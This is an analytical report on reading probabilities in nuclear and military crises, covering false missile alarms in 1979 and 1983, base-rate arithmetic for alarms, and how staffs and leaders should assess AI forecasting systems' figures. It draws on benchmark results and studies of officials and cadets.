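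The effect on risk taking is less clear. The psychologists Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 laboratory studies in 2016 and found that stress made choices slightly riskier and worse, by 0.17 standard deviations on average. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists experiments that found the opposite, or found that men and women reacted differently. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, had 120 people choose between gambles on two days, after either a stress test involving painful cold or a harmless substitute. Stress did not change the risks they took.

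Fear seems to make people more cautious. In a meta-analysis of 68 samples (9,544 participants), people who were more afraid or anxious took fewer risks and judged risks to be greater. The average correlation was 0.22, but results varied widely. Mara Mather, who reviewed research on stress, told the Association for Psychological Science (2012) that stressed people pay more attention to positive information and discount the negative. An adviser might therefore overrate a raid's chance of success when stressed and the chance of an attack when frightened, so moving every estimate in one direction won't correct for stress.

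These experiments resemble a crisis only loosely. The stress usually comes from holding a hand in ice water for a few minutes or giving a speech, and the stakes are small sums of money. Most of the experiments on risk measured which gamble people chose, not what probability they stated. In a real crisis, the stress may last for days and lives depend on the outcome, but officers have training and colleagues who can correct them.

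There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, and it doesn't match the laboratory findings well. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. On two of four measures, executives under more stress had handled information more carefully. But they had much longer to decide than a duty officer does, and none of this research tested officers who had to state the chance of an attack.

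### How warning centers report their confidence

American warnings of missile attack come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs with Canada. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explained that satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor and ground radars later track the missile itself. A natural event that sets off a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to do so in the other.

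When the satellites detect something, duty officers hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thinks the threat may be real, senior officers join a "threat assessment conference", and if it persists, the president joins a "missile attack conference". In 1979, officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four threats in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and none had ever led to a missile attack conference.

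During the second stage, the commander reports either high or low confidence that the threat is real. Marsh allowed about 30 seconds for this. In normal times, high confidence requires more than one family of sensors to confirm the launch, so the president learns whether the sensors agree but doesn't get a probability.

An attack warning rated "high confidence" can rest on less sensor evidence in a crisis than in calmer times. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in an appendix to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, on how NORAD reached its rating. It in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the agencies' view of whether an attack was likely. Any two were enough for high confidence, so when intelligence already pointed to war, only one sensor was needed. In a nuclear crisis, NORAD would also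 treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

A president who doesn't know this rule could count the crisis twice. The commander has already used the tension to reach "high confidence", and the president might then treat the same tension as further evidence that the assessment is true.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning displays and also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the signs of a full-scale strike on American command centers, bombers and missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him, according to the National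 Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

A declassified memo at the National Security Archive records that on November 9, 1979, a warning display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines while the sensors were working normally. The sensors had detected nothing. NORAD took eight minutes to assess its confidence that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

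In a story retold by Robert Gates, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates's account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when a faulty chip caused another false alarm. Hart and Goldwater put the start of that alarm at 2:26 a.m., which fits the hour of the call.

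Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Forden, Podvig and Postol, in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), think high clouds caused the false alarm by reflecting sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

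Petrov reported a false alarm. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, that the Americans would not start a war with five missiles, and that the new system might be unreliable. A visual check had also failed to confirm the launches. But he was never completely sure, and thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war somewhat exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, where officers would probably have recognized it as false anyway. Even if Soviet leaders had believed it, their procedure was to issue a preliminary command, which only made a launch order possible, and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig's account is more convincing than the BBC's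 statement that retaliation would have been almost certain, although he acknowledges that the Soviet record is fragmentary.

Checking whether an attack looked plausible helped Petrov in 1983, but it would have misled NORAD in 1979 because the simulated attack was realistic. Checking another sensor helped in both cases.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose intelligence officers put the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night at 1 in 100,000. This is the *prior*, the probability before any alarm. The sensors raise an alarm for 99 percent of attacks, and on 0.1 percent of nights without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 1 percent, though people may think an attack is almost certain because the sensors are so rarely wrong.

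Counting nights gives a very different answer. In 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, and the sensors would catch 99 of them. On the other 9,999,900 nights there would be about 10,000 false alarms. So only 99 of about 10,100 alarms would be real, or about 1 percent. As a formula, this is

(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098.

Ignoring the prior is called base-rate neglect, and it can happen in any search for something rare. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) works through almost the same figures for signals from extraterrestrials. If 10 signals in a million are artificial and a detector is 99.9 percent accurate, about 99 percent of its detections are false.

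The example's nightly false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is low. It means one false alarm about every three years, but Barrett and colleagues report that some years between 1977 and 1983 had two threat assessment conferences. With two false alarms a year, the chance that an alarm was real would fall to about 0.2 percent.

In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack is higher, so the same alarm implies a much higher probability that an attack is under way. The table also shows how that probability changes when a second sensor, equally accurate and independent of the first, detects nothing or agrees.

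| Prior chance of attack | After one alarm | Second sensor detects nothing | Second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% | 99.99% |

Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate from records, but they have no such record for the prior. Two advisers who put it at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 may both sound reasonable, yet after one alarm their estimates of the chance of attack would be 9 and 50 percent. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that figures in such calculations may be "fuzzy" because they rest on so little evidence. The false-alarm rate can also rise in a crisis, for example if officers count broken sensors as signs of attack. If it rose to 1 percent while the prior was 1 in 1,000, an alarm would mean a 9 percent chance of attack instead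 of 50 percent.

Checking a second sensor does more to settle whether an attack is under way than arguing about the prior. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the second sensor moves the estimate from 50 percent to 99.9 percent if it also detects an attack, or to 1 percent if it doesn't. But it must be independent of the first. In 1979, screens at three command posts showed an attack, and all three were displaying data from the same computer.

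Details of the alarm are also evidence. Suppose Petrov initially put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and the alarm raised his estimate to 50 percent. If a display of only five missiles was a tenth as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, his estimate should then have fallen to 9 percent.

### A briefing that takes one minute

A briefer with one satellite alarm and a prior probability of attack of 1 in 100,000 could say: "We have an alarm from one satellite. Out of 100 alarms like this, about 1 would be a real attack. That is enough to send the bomber crews to their aircraft, but far below the level you set for a launch. If the missiles are real, radar should pick them up within seven minutes. I will call you then with a new figure."

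The briefing gives one figure because stress impairs working memory. This is an inference from laboratory tasks, since Shields and colleagues did not study briefings. The figure should already include the prior, and the briefer should say so, or the leader may adjust for the crisis a second time. Intelligence officers can agree on the prior each day and prepare a card with the resulting figures, so that nobody has to calculate during an alarm.

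Giving the probability as a count has the best support. The evidence comes from the experiments by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage described in the previous section, though none of them involved a nuclear alarm.

The leader should set the threshold for each action beforehand, using the break-even rule. Suppose a mistaken launch would be 500 times as bad as losing the chance to launch before the missiles land. The threshold for launching is then a 99.8 percent probability of a real attack (500 / 501), and one alarm is not enough to reach it in any row of the table. The threshold for sending crews to their bombers is only 0.2 percent if the benefit in a real attack is 500 times the harm in a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater called this step prudent, but it may do more harm than it seems to. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with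 their own, and a defense official could not rule it out.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) offers theoretical support for planning the response in advance. It models the threshold at which an analyst should raise a warning, balancing false alerts against missed attacks and allowing for the time that response plans need. The model doesn't show that a frightened leader would keep to the threshold. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who assess an attack to be separate from those who respond to it. Everyone they asked agreed, but Hart and Goldwater found little or no formal study of the question.

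The briefer says what would change the estimate because a stressed leader may otherwise treat the first report as final. The arithmetic and the 1979 and 1983 alarms support this practice, but the alarms were not experiments. *Improving Time-Critical Decision Making in Life-Threatening Situations* (Cohen, 2008) proposes a general procedure for urgent decisions that also rests on case studies, two in total.

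Someone must also have the authority to say "unknown". Petrov had no rule about how long he could think, and his instructions were to rely on the computer. Marsh cites one definition of launch-on-warning in which any event that officers can't call harmless counts as a threat and leads to a launch, so an officer who honestly reported "unknown" would start a war. NORAD's commander, or the equivalent officer elsewhere, should be able to report "unknown", and the plan should then allow only steps that the leader can reverse. The evidence here is only a handful of incidents.

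If a submarine's missiles leave no time to decide, a better briefing can't help. The leader must have decided in advance whether to wait for the first explosions, as Soviet procedure allowed, and must have forces that can survive them.

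## Judging an AI system's probability before passing it on

An adviser can now get a probability from an AI system within minutes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave 7 percent and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

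A leader's staff could ask an AI system how likely an enemy is to retaliate for a strike. The answer would be an *AI probability*, which here means any figure an AI system gives for how likely an event is or how sure the system is of its answer. These figures measure at least five different things, though people tend to call them all "confidence".

### Five figures called "confidence"

Suppose an AI tool gives an officer a figure of 90 percent for the claim that a depot holds missiles. The meaning of that figure depends on the tool.

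An *image classifier* sorts pictures into categories. It gives each category a raw score, then converts those scores into percentages that add up to 100. "90 percent missile launcher" is therefore a comparison with only the other categories on the list, and an inflatable decoy may also be rated "90 percent missile launcher" if decoys aren't on the list. Developers can check the percentages against labeled pictures not used in training. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern classifiers were often overconfident, and that dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen number removed most of this error.

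Even a calibrated system's probabilities hold only for the mix of pictures in its test. If half of the test pictures showed launchers, a calibrated 90 percent means that the picture multiplied the odds of a launcher by nine. In a search area where only one building in 100 has a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same picture raises them to 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent.

A *next-word probability* comes from a language model, which writes by giving each possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability and choosing among them. If the officer asks whether the depot holds missiles, the model may give "Yes" a probability of 90 percent. That is the chance that the reply begins with "Yes", and rewording the question can change it while the evidence stays the same. The probability of a long answer means even less, because a sentence of 20 words at 90 percent each has an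 overall probability of 12 percent, whether or not it is true. Next-word probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such a test before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and less so afterwards.

The officer can also ask the model to write down a percentage. The model generates this *written percentage* as it does any other text, so only a record of earlier answers can show how reliable it is. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models released in 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade bets and the prices serve as probabilities. The models saw only the question and couldn't search for news. On the more recent half of the questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183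 to 0.192. Giving every question the same base rate would have scored a worse 0.216, and the smallest model did worse than that. Memory may explain some of this small lead for three of the Claude models, because their training data ran past the earliest of these events. But the fourth had the best score, and its training data apparently ended a few months before any of the events.

*Agreement among repeated answers* is the share of replies that match when someone asks a model the same question many times. If 18 of 20 replies place missiles in the depot, the agreement is 90 percent. This measures how stable the answer is. If the evidence supports a 60 percent chance that the missiles are there, and the model always gives the more likely answer, all 20 replies will agree, but there is a 40 percent chance that they are all wrong. Asking several models is only a limited check, because they tend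 to make the same mistakes. On the recent questions, Li, Li and Cong found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' errors.

A *forecasting pipeline* is a program that guides language models through research. The company Cassi AI's pipeline breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final figure.

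Developers can score a pipeline's past forecasts and use the results to correct new ones. One common method, Platt scaling, raises the odds to a power and multiplies them by a constant, with both numbers chosen to fit past outcomes. With a power of 1.5 and a constant of 1, 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89 percent (8 to 1). This correction can change which forecaster scores better in a comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 questions, where lower is better, while a human crowd scored 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

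A pipeline usually outputs an explanation with its probability, but the explanation may not show how the system produced that number. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that such systems can produce conclusions that their own earlier steps don't support.

### How accurate the best systems are

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and armed clashes. The rest are "market questions" from forecasting sites. One example, from the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would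 cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

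"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test did not detect a difference in accuracy between a system and the superforecasters. The test assumes that the two are equally accurate and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. That figure was 41 percent for Cassi and 14 to 16 percent for the other systems, so the gaps could easily be luck. But a test with too few questions can also miss a real difference.

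The institute also noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It therefore had to compare people and AI systems on different questions by adjusting for difficulty, and this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error overlapped substantially, and the institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

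Metaculus, a forecasting site, has more recent human forecasts. In its tournaments, a team of the ten best AI systems competes with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, the AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the AI team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

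| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places that summer. In the spring, the AI team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

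*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity on ForecastBench about eight months before the institute did, but *AI forecasting in 2026* expressed doubt that such early results settled the matter. The Metaculus rounds make the claim of parity much more credible. On public questions that resolve within a few months, the best pipelines are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI systems couldn't compete on political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), although by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

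### The dispute over questions and market prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has a commercial stake in the comparison and disputes its relevance. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* argues that dataset questions favor machines because the questions have long records and clear base rates, while the company's clients ask about new situations with little data. The company says that some market questions are really dataset questions, and its *Not So Fast* gives the example of whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also complains that the superforecasters answered once, under time pressure and largely alone, although they do best in teams that update their forecasts.

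The critique's most serious charge is that AI systems repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price for each market question. The institute itself had found that one model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts matched the prices exactly.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score that copying would get. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index on which always saying 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The table shows the scores on market questions in August 2026.

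| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who hands in the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the price, and none did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying doesn't explain why Cassi scored as well as they did. Dominus also cautions that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove a system copied it.

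How much most systems relied on the market price matters more to a government, because there should be no public market on a secret raid. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared systems with Polymarket prices on 54 questions. When the systems could search for information, the top six scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it on the same kind of index. Without search, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. Search probably helps because it gives a system the same public information that traders use.

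### Five models in the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested five language models on the Iran war while it was happening. They picked 11 moments, from the eve of the American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 to Iran's apology to its neighbors on 6 March. At each moment, they gave the models the news published up to then and asked three to five questions with checkable answers, 42 in all. Each model had to analyze the situation and end with a probability.

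Li, Li and Zhou scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the probability and the outcome, so higher is better and always saying 50 percent scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production. They averaged 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 both on whether it would cross new thresholds and on political signals and leadership. The researchers conclude that the models are more reliable at tracing the effects of a disruption than at interpreting ambiguous intentions.

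That conclusion is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. This scoring rule rewards exaggeration, like the "batting average" in the first section. The economic questions may simply have had more obvious answers, and bold figures score well on such questions. Li, Li and Zhou acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and treat the numbers as less important than the models' reasoning.

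Some answers also seem to have leaked into the news articles. When the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 95 percent and mentioned that Iranian missiles had already hit American bases in five countries. It also named the new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. Perhaps some news sites had updated their articles after publication.

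The individual scores show problems that the averages hide. They imply that, on the eve of the war, GPT-5.4 gave a 75 percent chance that the United States would strike Iran and a 60 percent chance that it would prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action. These outcomes are nearly mutually exclusive, so the two figures should add up to no more than about 100 percent, not 135. The total was above 100 percent for all five models. The researchers asked each question separately, and nothing required the answers to be consistent.

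The worst result was on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not withdrawn by the time of the study, but the scores imply that the models gave withdrawal a chance of 66 to 95 percent. The 66 came from Claude, which had written in the same answer that a formal withdrawal was unlikely. Claude may also have counted informal steps, since the question didn't define "withdraw". Anyone who forwarded the figure without the text would have told the leader to expect something Claude had called unlikely.

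### What a good average does not show

A benchmark average covers hundreds of questions, few of which resemble the one the leader faces. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.095 on 990 routine questions and 0.6 on ten questions about wars. Its overall average is 0.10, which looks excellent, even though its forecasts about wars are far worse than saying 50 percent every time.

The tests described above used public information, so a good score doesn't show how a system would weigh the secret evidence that gives a government its advantage, such as an intercepted order. A system on a classified network may be unable to search the web, while one that searches the web may reveal the government's plans through its queries. A system that uses both secret reports and the web may count the same evidence twice, for example if a defector's story is in a secret report and has also leaked to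 a newspaper.

Questions that begin "if we strike" are harder still, because the government will see only the outcome of the choice it makes. A system can also forecast well yet mislead the leader about what a strike would cause. In this invented record of 100 crises, wars spread more often after strikes.

| | Government struck | Government held back |
|---|---|---|
| Severe crises | War spread in 8 of 16 | War spread in 8 of 16 |
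| Mild crises | 0 of 4 | 0 of 64 |
| All crises | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A system that learned only the bottom row would give a 40 percent chance of a wider war after a strike and 10 percent otherwise. Both figures would be well calibrated, but striking adds no risk in this record. The figures differ because governments mostly struck in crises that were already severe. A leader comparing them would wrongly conclude that striking adds 30 points of risk. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking the system the causal question directly. That may help, but nobody can grade the answer afterwards, as the article concedes. The simulated game worlds described earlier allow such grading, though only against computer players.

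Underestimating the chance of a rare disaster barely worsens a system's average score. If an event has a 2 percent chance and a system always says 0.1 percent, its Brier score will average only 0.0004 worse than if it had said 2 percent. That difference is too small to notice on a leaderboard, but 2 percent was the break-even probability in the earlier example of an operation that might set off a wider war. In the Iran study, the five models' scores imply that they gave a 3 to 15 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons. Nobody had done so by the time of the study, so all five scored well, even though the difference between 3 and 15 percent could determine whether a plan is worth the risk.

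Enemies can feed a system false signals. Suppose a system puts the chance of an enemy attack at 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, and then receives a report of progress in peace talks. In past crises, such reports were half as common before attacks as before peaceful outcomes, so the system halves the odds to 3 to 2 and lowers its estimate to 60 percent. But if this enemy would plant the report whether or not it meant to attack, the estimate should have stayed at 75 percent. If it plants such reports mainly before attacking, the estimate should have risen.

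Before the Iran war, reports of progress at talks in Geneva led GPT-5.4 and Gemini to give diplomacy a 60 to 65 percent chance of taking priority. Li, Li and Zhou call this susceptibility to "diplomatic smokescreens", although they don't show that anyone had staged the talks to deceive. An enemy could also place bets to move a market price that AI systems follow. A benchmark about share prices and football gives little idea of how well a system handles deliberate deception.

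### What to ask before forwarding the figure

A staff can put these questions to whoever ran the system, and most of them take only a few minutes to answer.

1. Which kind of figure is it? A pipeline's forecast can go forward as a probability if someone has scored its earlier ones. An analyst should treat a classifier's score or agreement among repeated answers as one piece of evidence and combine it with the base rate.
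2. What would count as the event happening, and by what date? Read the full answer to check that the system answered that question.
3. What information did the system have, and how recent was it? List any important secret reports that it didn't see.
4. Did it see a market price or other people's forecasts? If so, run it again without them. If it did, the leader shouldn't count its figure as an independent opinion.
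5. How accurate has it been on similar questions, and how many were there? A record on interest rates doesn't support a forecast about a ceasefire.
6. Is the figure consistent? Ask separately for the chance that the event won't happen, and check that the two add up to about 100 percent.
7. Could the enemy have planted any of the evidence? Remove the doubtful reports, run the system again and tell the leader how far the figure moved.
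8. If the figure assumes a strike, what is the figure without one? Ask which evidence accounts for the difference, and whether it would still be there if the comparison covered only equally severe crises.
9. What did the staff's own analysts estimate before they saw the figure? They should write this down first, since a machine's number may influence them.
10. Which analyst will answer for it? If nobody on the staff can explain why the figure isn't 20 points higher or lower, it isn't ready for the leader.

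## How leaders and their staffs read an AI system's probability

After a staff checks an AI system's figure and passes it on, the leader still has to interpret it. No study has tested how presidents or prime ministers do this. The closest evidence comes from senior British officials, American military cadets and members of the public, none of whom had to use an AI probability to make a decision about a war.

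### What senior British officials wanted

In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues studied how British officials respond to intelligence produced partly or wholly with AI. They did the work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. They first held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a simulated election security crisis and responded to assessments based on the invented outputs of an AI classifier.

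The officials scrutinized the AI assessments much more closely than they usually scrutinize other intelligence. All were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could follow, and they wanted confirmation from sources people could interpret, such as secret reports or open sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would open an investigation based on an AI finding but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

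In the depot example, such officials would probably accept an AI system's report that trucks had arrived as a reason to send a drone. They would be warier of its claim that the enemy had moved the trucks because he expected a strike. A forecast of retaliation also depends on the enemy's reasons, so officials may trust AI least on the leader's most important question. Their caution was reasonable in early 2024. AI forecasters have since become about as accurate as the best human forecasters on public questions, so the same caution could now lead officials to ignore a useful probability.

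The officials also differed widely in how much they knew about AI. A few asked how the developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed before. They came to dominate the discussion, and the others could not follow parts of it. One participant "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". In a real crisis, an official who understands the model could end up with more influence than the experts on the enemy.

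Hughes and colleagues proposed layered reports, with a main text that anyone can understand and a technical annex, available on request, that covers the system's performance and limitations. They also proposed that an expert offer a short, optional briefing on the system before a high-stakes meeting. The officials in the exercise thought it essential to have an expert in the room to answer questions.

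An annex listing the system's limitations seems sensible, but a leader's staff may drop it, just as they may drop a table of probabilities. A limitation that could change the decision therefore belongs in the main text, where it may need only one sentence, such as "The system did not see the intercepted order."

The study also proposed that analysts reduce a model's error rates and other technical measures to two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence". They would use this rating when choosing the likelihood phrase and the confidence rating for the leader. The combined rating has the same weakness as the confidence ratings discussed earlier, because a reader who sees "low" can't tell whether the model is inaccurate or inconsistent.

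Another proposal was for the government to accredit AI systems that meet minimum standards. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from an American national laboratory, mentions a study in which certificates raised novices' trust in AI but could lower experts' trust if they looked like marketing. Leaders are usually novices with AI, and might take a certificate as proof that the system is good at the question at hand.

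The exercise involved only 16 people, who may have been more careful than usual because they knew researchers were watching them. There has been little direct follow-up. In March 2025 the UK government published its guide to explaining uncertainty and the *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*. The standards require analysts to fully reference the evidence for their judgments, which for an AI forecast would presumably mean listing the sources the system used. Dreslin and Baweja wrote in July 2025 that it was still unclear how analysts interpret an AI system's statements of uncertainty. They planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories but had not yet begun.

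A case from 2026 shows why officials need to know when AI has been used. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an AI-generated report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began planning a response. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites officials' warnings that such mishaps could cause "catastrophic miscalculations".

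That was a false claim, not a misread probability. But the officials in the British exercise could demand corroboration because they knew AI had produced the output. Participants in the British study generally thought a finished report rarely needed to do more than mention that AI had been used, and that some minor uses needed no label. That is reasonable for a tool that sorts documents, but if a claim could start a military operation, readers need to know that it came from an AI system and whether anyone has confirmed it.

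### Too much weight and too little

*Automation bias* is giving a machine's advice too much weight, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and in the five harder rounds one of the three features could be hidden completely.

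After giving a first answer, the cadet usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change the answer. In the "high confidence" version, the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in the "low confidence" version, testing and training were still under way. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. In some rounds the cadet received no advice, and the first answer stood.

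Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. These people were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice from either source | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds analyzed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
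| Estimated chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right, as a share of the easier rounds analyzed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI, but West Point also selects its students, so the difference may not come from training.

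The 45 percent in the last row is weak evidence that people distrust AI, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it as widespread algorithm aversion. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included rounds in which it agreed. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easier rounds. About 45 percent of all rounds had AI advice, so about 1,580 of the easier rounds should have had it, and Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592. If rounds with agreement were included, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would count as averse to algorithms.

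The testing label had a clearer effect on cadets, who changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Whether the adviser was labeled human or AI made almost no difference to them. Among the matched members of the public, neither label made a clear difference. The cadets' reaction is encouraging, because a leader should care more about an adviser's record than about whether it is a machine. But "high confidence" described how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Participants never saw a probability, so the experiment can't show whether they would have treated 60 percent differently from 90 percent.

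The members of the public came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), which covered 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and urban areas of China and Russia. In the full sample, people were more likely to change their answers after high-confidence advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance leveled off among those who knew most.

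This finding is a reason to be careful with the basic AI briefings that Hughes and colleagues recommend for decision-makers, because a short course might make a wary minister overconfident. That is only a possibility, since the study compared people with different backgrounds and didn't teach anyone. A course could reduce the risk by including cases in which a good system was wrong.

A good record can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more over-reliance errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A staff whose forecasting system has been right all year may therefore be more likely to miss its next error.

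Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as trusting it. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Dreslin and Baweja describe the evidence as more mixed. The aircraft's transponder indicated a commercial flight, but officers reported that it was descending toward the ship.

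### Why a long answer seems more reliable

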